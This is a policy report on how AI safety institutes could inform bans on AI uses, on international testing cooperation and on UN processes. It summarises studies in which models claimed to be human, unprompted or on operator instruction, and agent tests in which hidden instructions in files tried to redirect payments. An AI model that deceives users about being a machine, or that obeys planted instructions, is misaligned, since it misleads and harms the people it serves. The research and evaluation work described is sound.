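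## How could institutes help decide which uses to prohibit?

A test of an AI model can't settle whether a country should ban a particular use of AI. Suppose an institute tested a government's social scoring system and found it accurate and secure. Most opponents would still object, because they worry about the power it gives officials over everyone else, and that power is greater when the system works well.

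The same goes for mass surveillance. If a city's cameras often misidentify people, a test can expose the errors, which are a good reason not to use the cameras. But a ban that rests only on errors loses its justification once the supplier fixes them. Legislators who think the police shouldn't follow innocent people around a city have to defend that view as a matter of rights, however accurate the cameras are.

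Evidence helps more with the rest of the decision. Legislators need to know how common a use is, how much harm it does and how much AI adds to that harm. They also need to know whether safeguards would be enough, and whether anyone could detect and punish a breach. UK AISI has answered some of these questions in its work on fraud, AI agents, impersonation and child abuse images.

### How much does AI help fraudsters?

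Fraud is already a crime, so legislatures don't need an institute's advice on whether to prohibit it. It is harder to decide whether to also restrict AI models that could help people commit fraud. That decision depends partly on how much help the models give, which Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) measured for 14 models in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*.

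The researchers worked with police and policy experts on three crimes: romance scams, identity theft, and impersonating a chief executive to trick staff into sending money. For each crime they wrote a sequence of 12 requests, covering six stages from planning to reaching more victims. One version stated the criminal purpose, while another gave an innocent reason, such as preparing a talk on security. They also varied the criminal's skills and tried jailbreaks, for a total of 20,088 evaluations. Another AI model graded each answer from 1 to 6 both on how ready it was to use in a crime and on how much it improved on a web search.

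Most answers were of little use to a criminal. On readiness, 88.5% scored 1 or 2, meaning that the model refused or gave only generic information, and 67.5% scored 1 or 2 on information. Only 5.6% reached level 4 on readiness, where a criminal could use the material immediately. The figure was 22.5% for "uncensored" models, which have been retrained to remove their safeguards. Giving an innocent reason for the request raised the average score by 0.86 points for readiness and 1.20 for information. Larger and newer models weren't consistently more helpful.

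The institute's summary, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, concludes that the risk depends on safeguards rather than capability, and that the most helpful answers came almost entirely from open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. The paper's evidence for this is stronger for ready-to-use material than for information. For information, uncensored models reached level 4 in 10.7% of answers, compared with 7.5% for all models.

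These results would help a legislator choose what to regulate. They suggest that restricting the distribution of uncensored models would do more to reduce fraud than limiting model size, although the restriction would be hard to enforce against copies people already have. The results don't show how much fraud AI causes. The researchers had no comparison group using ordinary web search and relied on experts to judge what a search would find. They tested only text, although much of the reported fraud involves fake images and video. Some of the models they tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, are more than a year old.

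The total harm is even less certain. Mai and colleagues cite a police figure of £106 million a year for romance fraud in the UK, but it doesn't separate out AI's share. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* surveys 27 estimates of worldwide cybercrime damage and reports that published figures range from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. Security companies may have inflated some of these figures for commercial reasons. An institute could help legislators by telling them which figures to ignore.

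### How quickly is a use spreading?

AI agents act through tools that people connect to them, such as a web browser or a payment service. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 of these tools, collected from public websites to find out what people were building agents to do. Developers created the tools between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main standard for connecting agents to other software.

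An AI model sorted the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it, and those that act on the outside world, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people checked samples and agreed with this sorting 81% of the time. Over the 16 months, tools that act rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads.

Finance was small but growing quickly. According to UK AISI's *How are AI Agents used?*, the number of MCP servers (packages of tools) that could make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later. Many were for cryptocurrency, where a mistaken payment may be impossible to reverse. The project was a collaboration with the Bank of England.

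Suppose a parliament was considering a ban on AI agents that make large payments without a person's approval. These figures would show that the tools were spreading, so any ban should probably come soon. Public tools can also be an early sign of what large companies will offer. Stein found an unofficial tool for Google Calendar from December 2024. Anthropic added its own in April 2025, and OpenAI did in August.

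However, a download shows only that someone installed a tool, not that an agent used it, let alone that a payment was fraudulent or unapproved. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download figures. The method also misses private tools, so it is a poor way to look for the uses that worry human-rights campaigners most. A ministry building a social scoring system, for example, would have little reason to publish its tools.

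### Who should be responsible when a chatbot claims to be human?

A ban on AI systems posing as humans is easier to test than most limits on use. UK AISI's *RealityTest* first surveyed 500 people in the UK and drew on 50 Reddit discussions to find out when people are unsure whether they're talking to a machine. Then 784 people from 49 countries typed or spoke the questions they would ask in those situations. Only 31% asked directly. Others asked things like "Are you married?" or requested a cupcake recipe to see whether they would get one.

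The researchers asked 17 text models and 6 speech models the resulting 3,152 questions. When the models were asked directly, the share of answers disclosing that they were AI ranged from 8% to 92% for text models and from 10% to 57% for speech models. Adding the instruction "Never say you are AI" cut the rate to between 3% and 27%. The rate for one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models fell from almost 90% to below 5%.

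*Is This a Bot?* reports that all eight leading models Wynne tested hid that they were AI when the operator told them to. Seven also claimed to be human without being told to, when this helped with their task.

The main lesson for legislators is that the law should cover both the company that develops a model and the business that uses it. Developers need to be covered because some models claim to be human without being told to, and businesses because they could override a developer's efforts to prevent this with a one-sentence instruction.

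An inspector could also check compliance by putting questions like the benchmark's to a company's customer-service line, but would need to use many different wordings. Wording explained 26–37% of the variation in the benchmark's results, while the choice of model explained 10–18%. An inspector who asked only "Are you a robot?" could easily approve a system that misleads people who ask in other ways.

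Whether people always have a right to know they are talking to a machine is a separate question. Someone who chooses to talk to a fictional companion may not want reminders, but UK AISI notes that people's awareness that it is a machine can fade over time. Legislators have to decide whether to protect the user's choice or require reminders. The EU and California already require some disclosure, based on the judgement that people deserve honesty rather than on this benchmark.

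### How can testers help enforce a ban that already exists?

British law already forbids making or possessing child sexual abuse material, including images made entirely with AI, and Parliament didn't need tests of AI models to decide this. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) disputes the argument that synthetic images do less harm because no child was directly abused to make them, pointing out that offenders also use AI to make new images of past victims, and to groom and extort children.

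But the ban also stopped developers and charities from checking directly whether a model would produce the material, because a successful test would itself have been a crime. In November 2025 the government proposed letting ministers authorise selected organisations to run such tests (*New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, 2025). UK AISI helped shape the proposal and planned to work with the Home Office on the conditions for testing, including protection for the researchers' wellbeing.

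The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent on 29 April, according to the government's page on the Act. The government's factsheet on child sexual abuse material says the Act lets ministers permit testing. It also makes it an offence to adapt, possess or supply an AI system made to generate child sexual abuse material, with a maximum sentence of five years. The official text of the section for England and Wales, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, has been labelled "Prospective", so the offence may not be in force yet.

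Testing before release can't solve the whole problem. In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, UK AISI acknowledges that offenders will keep trying to misuse models after release, especially open-weight models on their own computers. In December 2025 it published a safety protocol with Thorn, a child-protection organisation. The protocol advises developers on safer design, and advises the websites that host models on monitoring, access controls and responding to misuse.

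Counts of AI-generated child sexual abuse material are easy to misread. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, identified about 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. In *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, the IWF explains that the total depends partly on where its analysts look. Between the first ten months of 2024 and the same period in 2025, its reports more than doubled, from 199 to 426, while the number of images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560. Reports can rise while images fall because a report is a web page, which may contain one image or many. The number in the most severe category rose, so the fall in the total is not very reassuring.

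Other governments can avoid Britain's difficulty by writing a narrow exemption for authorised testers into a new ban from the beginning.

### What did the Athens Roundtable recommend?

On 4 December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries met privately in London to discuss which AI risks are unacceptable. They included people from AI safety institutes, frontier developers, the OECD and UNESCO. The session was part of the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the rule of law. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises the discussion and notes that its proposals had notable support but not full consensus. Like the Global Call's workshops, the session probably attracted people who already favoured red lines.

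On manipulation, participants discussed banning the release of systems with "superhuman persuasion", which could change beliefs or create emotional attachments on a scale that threatens many users' ability to think for themselves. Participants were especially worried about hidden loyalty, where a system secretly serves the company behind it rather than the user. They also wanted to forbid AI systems from encouraging self-harm and to ban the public release of systems that can generate child sexual abuse material.

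An institute could help with part of this, since UK AISI's persuasion experiments already measure how far a conversation changes people's opinions. But participants saw no easy way to define "material" manipulation, or to prove that a system caused a particular person's psychological harm, which may appear much later. Several argued that governments may never act if they wait for the "quantifiable evidence" that industry demands. Others warned that broad bans on children's use of AI could restrict their freedom of expression. Both concerns are reasonable, and more testing would not fully resolve either.

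The group's recommendations for protecting children go well beyond testing a model once:

- **Before release:** Developers of systems for children would complete a child-rights impact assessment and pass an independent audit, under rules about as strict as those for medicines.
- **After release:** Companies would monitor widely used systems and report incidents, because harm can build up over many conversations.
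- **To measure manipulation:** Researchers would run uplift studies that also measure what AI achieves alone.

On human rights and justice, participants discussed banning the use of AI to decide criminal punishments or to profile people for their political beliefs. They also wanted people to have a way to challenge any AI decision that seriously affects their lives. The summary proposes no model tests for these limits.

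Participants thought AI safety institutes would be useful for setting workable thresholds for advanced capabilities, such as self-improvement. They looked to the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human-rights organisation, to promote fair procedures and the right to challenge decisions. They also suggested that UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law, could draft model laws for countries to adapt. Under another proposal, governments would set safety requirements and license private organisations to check that developers meet them. A developer that failed to meet them could lose its licence to operate.

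### Who should do what?

A national government could divide the work similarly. The table shows how it might do so for a proposed ban on using AI to score benefit claimants for trustworthiness.

| Body | Main question | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Human-rights or equality body | Whose rights does the use threaten? | Hear from claimants and explain what would be wrong even with accurate scores |
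| AI safety institute | What can the systems do, and would safeguards hold? | Test whether ordinary models can produce the scores, and whether an inspector could detect this |
| Data-protection authority | Who is doing this, and with what data? | Inspect agencies' records and order them to stop unlawful scoring |
| Parliament | Should the use be illegal? | Decide on the ban, its exceptions and the penalties |
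| Courts | Has someone broken the law, and is the law itself compatible with rights? | Hear cases from claimants and agencies |

The institute's evidence should carry more weight for some bans than for others. A legislator can start by asking whether the use would still be wrong if the system worked perfectly. For social scoring, many people would answer yes. Parliament could then ban it without waiting for the institute, whose work would mainly help with drafting and enforcing the law. The case for banning highly persuasive chatbots depends much more on how they affect people, so Parliament would need better evidence first.

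Parliament or the rights body should set the question first, so that the institute doesn't just study what it already knows how to test. The institute should then publish its answer, including its uncertainties, before the vote. After the ban takes effect, the institute could lend its testers to the data-protection authority, which can investigate organisations but may not have staff who can examine a frontier model.

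The five bodies will work more slowly than one would, and each may assume that another is dealing with a problem. According to the World Economic Forum paper, limited resources and differences between countries' laws also make red lines harder to enforce. To avoid gaps, Parliament should name in each ban one body responsible for finding breaches. For most uses, this should be a regulator with the power to inspect the organisations involved.

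### Do the institutes neglect rights?

The institutes' published work gives some support to this objection. Many titles in UK AISI's list of posts up to late October 2026 concern cyber attacks, jailbreaks or loss of control, but none mentions discrimination, social scoring or surveillance. Titles are an imperfect guide to content, but three years of them give a fair idea of the institute's priorities. The American centre's mandate is even narrower because it emphasises national security.

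The work on fraud, impersonation and child abuse shows that UK AISI's scope is wider than its name suggests. It has also studied how chatbots flatter users and influence voters. But most of this work concerns harm by criminals, companies or the models themselves. Social scoring and mass surveillance are often done by governments, and UK AISI is part of one. It also works with the police and national security agencies, which may want to use surveillance themselves. Even if it studied police surveillance honestly, many people would have good reason to want a second opinion.

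It might therefore be a mistake to make the institutes responsible for rights as well. A small technical body could do the work badly, and ministers could use it as an excuse to neglect the bodies that know the subject. Governments would do better to give rights bodies and data-protection authorities money to hire their own testers, and the right to request tests from the institute. The institute would publish any refusal and the reasons for it. Otherwise, governments may have detailed evidence about fraud but very little about their own conduct.

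### Do technical bodies have the legitimacy to judge uses?

The objection to letting unelected testers set capability limits applies just as much to letting them decide which uses to prohibit. The division of labour described above partly answers it, because Parliament makes the decision.

But measurement involves value judgements too. Mai and colleagues chose which crimes to study with advice from law enforcement and policy experts, whose priorities may differ from those of victims. Stein classed tools as high-stakes using a survey of how much workers in different occupations think their decisions affect other people or their employer. This shortcut is sensible, but it could miss a tool that does serious harm in a job whose decisions seem minor. A legislator who sees only the final percentage may not notice these choices.

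An institute can reduce this problem by consulting the people a use affects before designing a study, and by publishing its methods so others can repeat the work with different assumptions. UK AISI released the full dataset and benchmark for RealityTest, but it shares the prompts and detailed marking schemes for the fraud study only with verified researchers, because criminals could use them. That restriction is justified, but because of it, a parliament should ask an independent researcher to check the fraud results before relying on them.

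## How do the institutes work together across borders?

A parliament that wants a second opinion on its own institute's results could ask an institute in another country. Nine countries and the European Union compare their methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). They have held three joint testing exercises and agreed on some rules for good evaluation. They have not published any agreement on how dangerous a model would have to be for all of them to call it unacceptable.

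### How the Network began

In May 2024, ten countries and the EU promised at the Seoul summit to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the international network of AI safety institutes there. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) points out that the founding statement set no specific goals and said only that cooperation "may include" coordinating research and exchanging evaluations, for example. Germany and Italy signed the statement but didn't become members of the network. In September 2024, the US government announced that Kenya would be the last member for now.

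The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In San Diego in December 2025, its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, and Britain became the coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new name reflected the group's evolving priorities. The US centre had removed "safety" from its own name six months earlier, so the change may also have made membership easier to defend in Washington. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes US participation in national terms, as a way to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

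By July 2026 the Network still had only its original ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and no Latin American country belongs. India isn't a member, although the Network planned to meet at India's AI summit in early 2026.

China is the most important country missing from this joint work. Its companies make several of the leading open-weight models that the British and American institutes have tested, but no Chinese body has helped to agree the testing methods. The Chinese government could easily dismiss an unfavourable result as the work of its rivals, particularly because the American centre's mandate includes assessing adversaries' AI.

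### What have the joint tests taught them?

Members held the first joint exercise in November 2024. Its main lesson, quoted in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, was that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". Two governments that share a red line might therefore disagree about whether a model had crossed it only because their testers had set up the test differently.

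Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) presented the exercise in Paris in February 2025. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The models only had to answer in conversation, and a single AI model judged the answers.

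By July 2025, when the Network's directors met in Vancouver, members had moved on to testing AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes their two-part joint exercise in full.

| | Fraud and leaked information | Cyber attack |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | Singapore | United Kingdom |
| Other institutes | Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea | Australia and the EU AI Office also ran tests; Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped with analysis |
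| Models tested | Model A (larger, closed) and Model B (smaller, open-weight) | Models E and F (both open-source) |
| Tasks | 156 in each of nine languages | 40 from Cybench and 79 from Intercode, two public sets of hacking tasks |
| Attempts at each task | One | Ten |

The members wanted to improve their methods rather than judge products, so they didn't name the models. Leaving out the names makes it easier for institutes to admit that a test went badly, but it also prevents governments from using the results to decide whether to trust a particular system.

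The United States isn't listed as a participant in the Paris or Vancouver exercises, although it sent representatives to Vancouver, according to the Australian Department of Industry. The cyber testers also used a version of Cybench that the American centre published. Most frontier developers are American, so the exercises lacked the member whose testing practices probably matter most to those companies.

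#### Fraud and leaked information

The agents worked in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Most of the tasks came from public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud. The agents' tools only simulated sending money or searching files, so a mistake couldn't hurt anyone.

Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed by refusing. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed if it ignored the instruction. Other harmless requests carried a risk the user hadn't mentioned. For example, one user asked an agent to post some tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contained a password.

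Model A passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and Model B between 14% and 35%. In the earlier conversational exercise, the best pass rates reached about 99%. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model that refuses to describe a fraud may still help commit one when it has tools.

An agent could fail by doing harm, by refusing a harmless request, or by being unable to finish one. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. A legislator who read Model A's average pass rate of 46% as a measure of safety alone would think the model more dangerous than the evidence shows.

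Results did not vary consistently by language. Scores were slightly higher in English overall, at about 40%, but only because of Model A. When tested in Telugu, Model B gave only about half its answers in the right language. With 156 tasks and one attempt at each, a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks, so small gaps between languages mean little.

Each institute's staff marked the results by hand and compared their marks with those of two AI judges. One judge disagreed with the humans in about 23% of cases on average and the other in about 28%, and the judges were usually more lenient. In one task, a user told an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and both judges classed the request as harmless. But in Mandarin, the judges were stricter than the humans. UK AISI concluded that AI judges can't yet reliably replace people in assessing what agents do. Automated marking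 would make it much cheaper to check a red line in many countries, but this result suggests institutes would still need to pay people to check the marking.

The human markers didn't always agree either. They had to decide, for example, whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases before the test begins. Countries with different privacy laws may find this hard, even with better statistics.

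Translation caused failures unrelated to safety. Testers had to translate parts of the tools' code as well as the tasks, and sometimes changed a name in one but not the other. The simulated tools were also sometimes unrealistic. For example, an imitation of GitHub, a website where programmers share code, didn't support the ordinary search commands that agents kept using. Such faults may have helped agents notice that they were in a simulation, which happened in at least seven English cases.

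Two institutes also tried variations. South Korea changed the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and found no significant effect on safety. It also found that larger models generally passed more often than smaller ones, with one unexplained exception in the fraud tasks. France noticed that the judges' instructions included a question about the type of task, which the testers already knew. It replaced that question with one on whether the agent's tools had worked, so that testers could better distinguish a safe agent from an incompetent one.

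#### Cyber attack

The cyber testers began with identical settings and then changed one thing at a time. The changes mattered less than they expected. Rewording the agents' instructions or removing one of their tools had no significant effect on the success rate. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect by far, because both models found Cybench much harder than Intercode. If a government is told that a model "succeeds at half of all hacking tasks", that figure depends as much on the tasks as on the model.

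Model E got worse at higher temperatures, while Model F barely changed. (UK AISI's summary swaps the two models.) Other testers should therefore run a few quick trials to find good settings for each model before the full test.

Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Model E hit the limit in about 81% of its failures on Cybench but used most of its tokens unproductively, whereas Model F tended to stop early. UK AISI warned that more capable models might behave differently, and in its 2026 cyber tests, newer models were still improving at 50 million tokens. An international standard that had fixed the limit at 2.5 million in 2025 would have made the newer models look much safer than they were. The institutes instead gave more durable advice, telling testers to try several limits on a comparable model and choose one beyond the point where extra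 tokens stop helping.

Running ten attempts instead of five did little to reduce the uncertainty in the average success rate across a benchmark. But a single attempt at any one task could easily give a misleading result. Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 57% of the Intercode tasks, and Model E did so for 49%.

The models also ran into faults in the simulated computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable by other routes, but weaker models may have failed them because of the faults. UK AISI advises testers to check that success is possible on every task.

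### What did the members agree in 2026?

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight areas of consensus that the Network published in February 2026. The Network agreed that testers should decide what an evaluation is for before designing it, and choose methods that suit that purpose. Testers should explain their methods so that others can repeat the work. They should also check the quality of the work and state how uncertain the results are. Each evaluation should have its own section in the report, and a policymaker should be able to understand the main findings. Testers should also consider different languages and cultures.

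Few scientists would object to any of this. The questions that members left open were harder:

- Should every evaluation start from a theory of how an ability could lead to harm?
- What should testers do first when they lack time and money?
- Which details should they publish, and which should they keep secret?
- How closely should everyone follow the same report template?
- How should they test a whole AI system, including its tools and safeguards, rather than just the model?

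Theories of harm are particularly important for red lines because, without one, two institutes can agree on a model's score and still have no reason to call the model dangerous.

NIST called the consensus "preliminary" and noted that it reflected much of the American centre's work, including its recently released draft guidance. The Network's later document also builds on that draft. The Americans may have missed two of the joint exercises, but they have strongly influenced the written rules.

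#### The first best-practice document

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026, as they completed *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guide is for outside testers who use existing question sets and have software or another AI model mark the answers.

Its advice on comparing models would be useful for any shared limit. Testers should mark every model's answers by the same criteria, but they may need to prompt models differently, because a prompt that suits one model can hide what another can do. If governments want to apply one threshold to several companies, they should therefore require the same marking scheme and equal effort in preparing each model, rather than identical prompts.

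Testers who adjust their prompts should try them first on two to five items, then tune them on about 70–80% of the set and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score. They should record the exact model version, whether its safeguards were on, and which company was running it, because different hosts can run the same model in ways that change its ability. Testers should also compare some early results with published scores, since a large gap may mean they have a faulty copy.

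The guide doesn't cover tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, uplift studies, measurements of how a model tends to behave, or how to interpret results. These subjects matter most for red lines on cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The guide could help a hospital choose between two chatbots, but it would be little help to a government deciding whether a model like GPT-6 Astra had become too dangerous.

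Members may fill part of this gap soon. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says they will focus particularly on agents next. Individual members have also published answers to some of the questions left open in February. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems. France advised testers with few resources to ask first which decision their work will inform and what result would change it, then to start with light tests and test in more depth only if those find something.

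### Why is it hard to share results?

At their first meeting, the members promised to share research, their own evaluation results and technical tools "as appropriate". This wording lets each institute withhold almost anything, and institutes often have good reasons to do so.

If an institute passed on a company's commercial secrets, the company might stop showing it models, as companies in Britain and America are free to do. Governments also worry about losing a technological lead or exposing a weakness to a hostile state. A precise account of how testers got a model to help with a weapon could also teach someone else to do it.

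In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) proposed that the two institutes sort this information by asking whether it might contain commercial secrets, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security.

| Advice to the UK and US | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share with the Network by default | Lessons about running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
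| Decide case by case | Early research, detailed test methods, forecasts of future abilities, test results once a model is public |
| Don't share with the whole Network for now | Access to unreleased models, test results before release, detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers, model weights |

Thurnherr argues that Britain and America would benefit from sharing more. If institutes used similar methods, companies would face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. Institutes could also avoid repeating each other's work, though some repetition is useful as an independent check.

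Most of what the Network has published so far belongs in the first row. UK AISI has made its testing software, Inspect, freely available, and in 2026 it added a practical guide called the Engineering Playbook. AISI says it shares these tools to make it easier for others to start testing. With them, a small institute could run a serious evaluation without first spending two years building software.

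But the last row contains the information that would matter most for an international red line. Suppose UK AISI found that an unreleased model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Under Thurnherr's scheme, Kenya might learn this only after the model was on sale there. Leaks are dangerous enough to justify keeping the details secret, but an institute could send the other members a short warning that a forthcoming model had failed an agreed test, without revealing the prompts or the developer. The developer might still object, so its agreement with the institute would need to allow such warnings.

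Canada's institute has since argued for something similar, although not specifically for unreleased models. In a paper published with the Seoul meeting, it called for testers to be as open as possible about a test's purpose and methods, while withholding dangerous datasets and ways to get around safeguards.

Thurnherr also warned that Britain and the US might not always have better information than the other members. Britain briefly lost some of its advantage in September 2026, when the White House asked developers to let US authorities review new models first.

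### Agreements between two countries

Two governments that trust each other can share more than a group of ten can, and Thurnherr suggests that close allies might share some of the most sensitive information with each other. In April 2024, Britain and America signed a memorandum on cooperation between their institutes. Whittaker explains in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that both institutes worked with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 to test and strengthen the companies' safeguards. The two institutes have also written a joint paper on analysing the records of a model's work, and in July 2026 they assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 together.

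This is probably the most productive partnership between any two institutes, but it couldn't prevent the White House request.

Britain also has a partnership with Canada's institute, announced in UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024), and another with France, according to CSIS. Its clearest practical cooperation with Australia is the 2025 cyber exercise, where the EU's AI Office was the only other Network member to run tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Germany is in a weaker position because it has no seat in the Network and takes part only through the EU. A direct agreement with Britain could let German testers work on methods before the Network publishes them.

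Bilateral agreements are quick to make and suit secret work. But countries without a frontier developer or a large institute have little to offer a partner, so they may see only what the others decide to publish.

### How could shared methods become formal standards?

A standard is an agreed way of doing something. Most standards are voluntary, but lawmakers can make one binding by referring to it in a law. A test that institutes now use by choice could therefore become one that every developer has to pass.

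Countries can also share a standard for measurement without accepting the same risks. CSIS compares this with car safety, where governments can use the same scale but require different levels on it. Britain might ban the release of a model that takes over one simulated network in five, while another country might allow up to one in two, and both would know that their disagreement was about the limit.

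*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) compares three groups of countries that could write standards with the institutes' help.

| Who would take part | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The countries that signed the Seoul Declaration, and the EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
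| The US and China, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to an AI incident |
| The existing global standards committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting how models work |

The Network resembles Fort's first group. Its members are few, technically skilled and mostly allied, so they could revise a standard quickly when models improve. Fort thought such a group well suited to agreeing on safety thresholds, but the Network hasn't published any. Most institutes would also need wider mandates and more staff to write standards. And China would have little reason to accept a threshold that its competitors wrote without it.

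Talks that included China would deal with that problem, and Fort suggests starting with incident plans because these could build trust. The talks would require strong political support on both sides and might exclude the smaller countries that have to live with the results.

The global committee belongs jointly to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission. In August 2024 it had 39 full members, including Brazil and India, and had published 31 AI standards. Each country has one representative, usually its national standards body, so an institute would normally act as an adviser. The committee can revise a standard at any time but usually does so only every five years, while in 2026 UK AISI's cyber tests became too easy within months. The committee also charges for most of its standards, which doesn't suit rules that anyone should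 be able to check.

Fort doesn't think governments have to choose one of these. The institutes could write a standard among themselves and then submit it to the global committee. That seems the best route for test methods, because the institutes could start using the standard while the slower process continued. For a threshold, it might be better to involve China from the beginning, since it would be harder to persuade the Chinese government to accept a number that had already been set.

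The United States has begun a similar effort on its own. In May 2026 NIST announced that a group in its AI consortium of companies and other organisations would work on "zero drafts" of testing standards. These are thorough early versions that NIST can pass to the private bodies that write formal standards. They should save time, but whoever writes the first draft strongly influences the final one, and the consortium also aims to promote American AI.

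The EU has a way to give shared methods more force. Its code of practice requires companies that sign it to show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible, and the AI Office could treat use of the Network's methods as good evidence of this. CSIS hoped in 2024 that the Network's work would help the EU write the code, but the code came out in July 2025, a year before the Network's first best-practice document. The methods would now have to be adopted through later revisions of the code or decisions by the AI Office.

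For now, Britain is advising developers rather than imposing requirements on them. UK AISI set out this advice in its October 2026 paper, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. A government that later wants to make the advice compulsory will have to decide which parts are precise enough for an inspector to check.

Rebecca Finlay, who leads the non-profit Partnership on AI, proposes linking the institutes' work with the UN Scientific Panel to bring in a more global view of what to measure (Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*).

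## How could their work support recommendations at the United Nations?

The UN Scientific Panel that Finlay has in mind already uses some of the institutes' work. Its first report, from July 2026, draws on UK AISI's research into political persuasion. But the Panel is only allowed to describe evidence, and there is no sign yet that governments have used the Panel's work to recommend a red line.

### Who can recommend what?

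Most UN recommendations come from the General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote. Its resolutions can carry political weight, but they generally don't bind anyone. The Security Council can make binding decisions, although each of its five permanent members, including the United States, China and Britain, can veto them.

*Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025), a resolution adopted on 26 August 2025, created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss it. The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, so no country had to declare itself for or against.

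#### The Scientific Panel

The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may have the same nationality or affiliation, and UN employees can't join. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and members promise not to take instructions from any government. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist.

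The Panel's job is to review existing research. It doesn't test models, so it depends on what institutes, companies and universities choose to publish. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It could report that a model's safeguards fail, for example, but it couldn't tell governments to ban the model.

The resolution also keeps both bodies out of military matters. In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the members took this to exclude autonomous weapons, and chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military. At least two of the Global Call's ten examples, AI control of nuclear weapons and weapons that kill without meaningful human control, therefore seem to be outside the Panel's remit. The Panel could consider UK AISI's study of novices planning to produce a virus, but probably not a test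 of how much a model could help a state's weapons programme.

#### The Global Dialogue

The Dialogue lasts up to two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary. The summary is their own account of the discussion, so governments don't commit themselves to anything by speaking at the Dialogue.

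The second Dialogue could have more effect. Its co-chairs must hold talks between governments to agree "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital technology, in the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027. Governments could put a red line into a UN text at either stage if enough of them wanted it. The Assembly may also decide during the review whether the Panel and the Dialogue should continue.

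The meeting will take place in New York on 3–4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The co-chairs are the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, which has its own AI safety institute.

### What has the Panel found?

The Panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report about three months later. The UN News article *‘The science is here’* (2026) called the report the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts.

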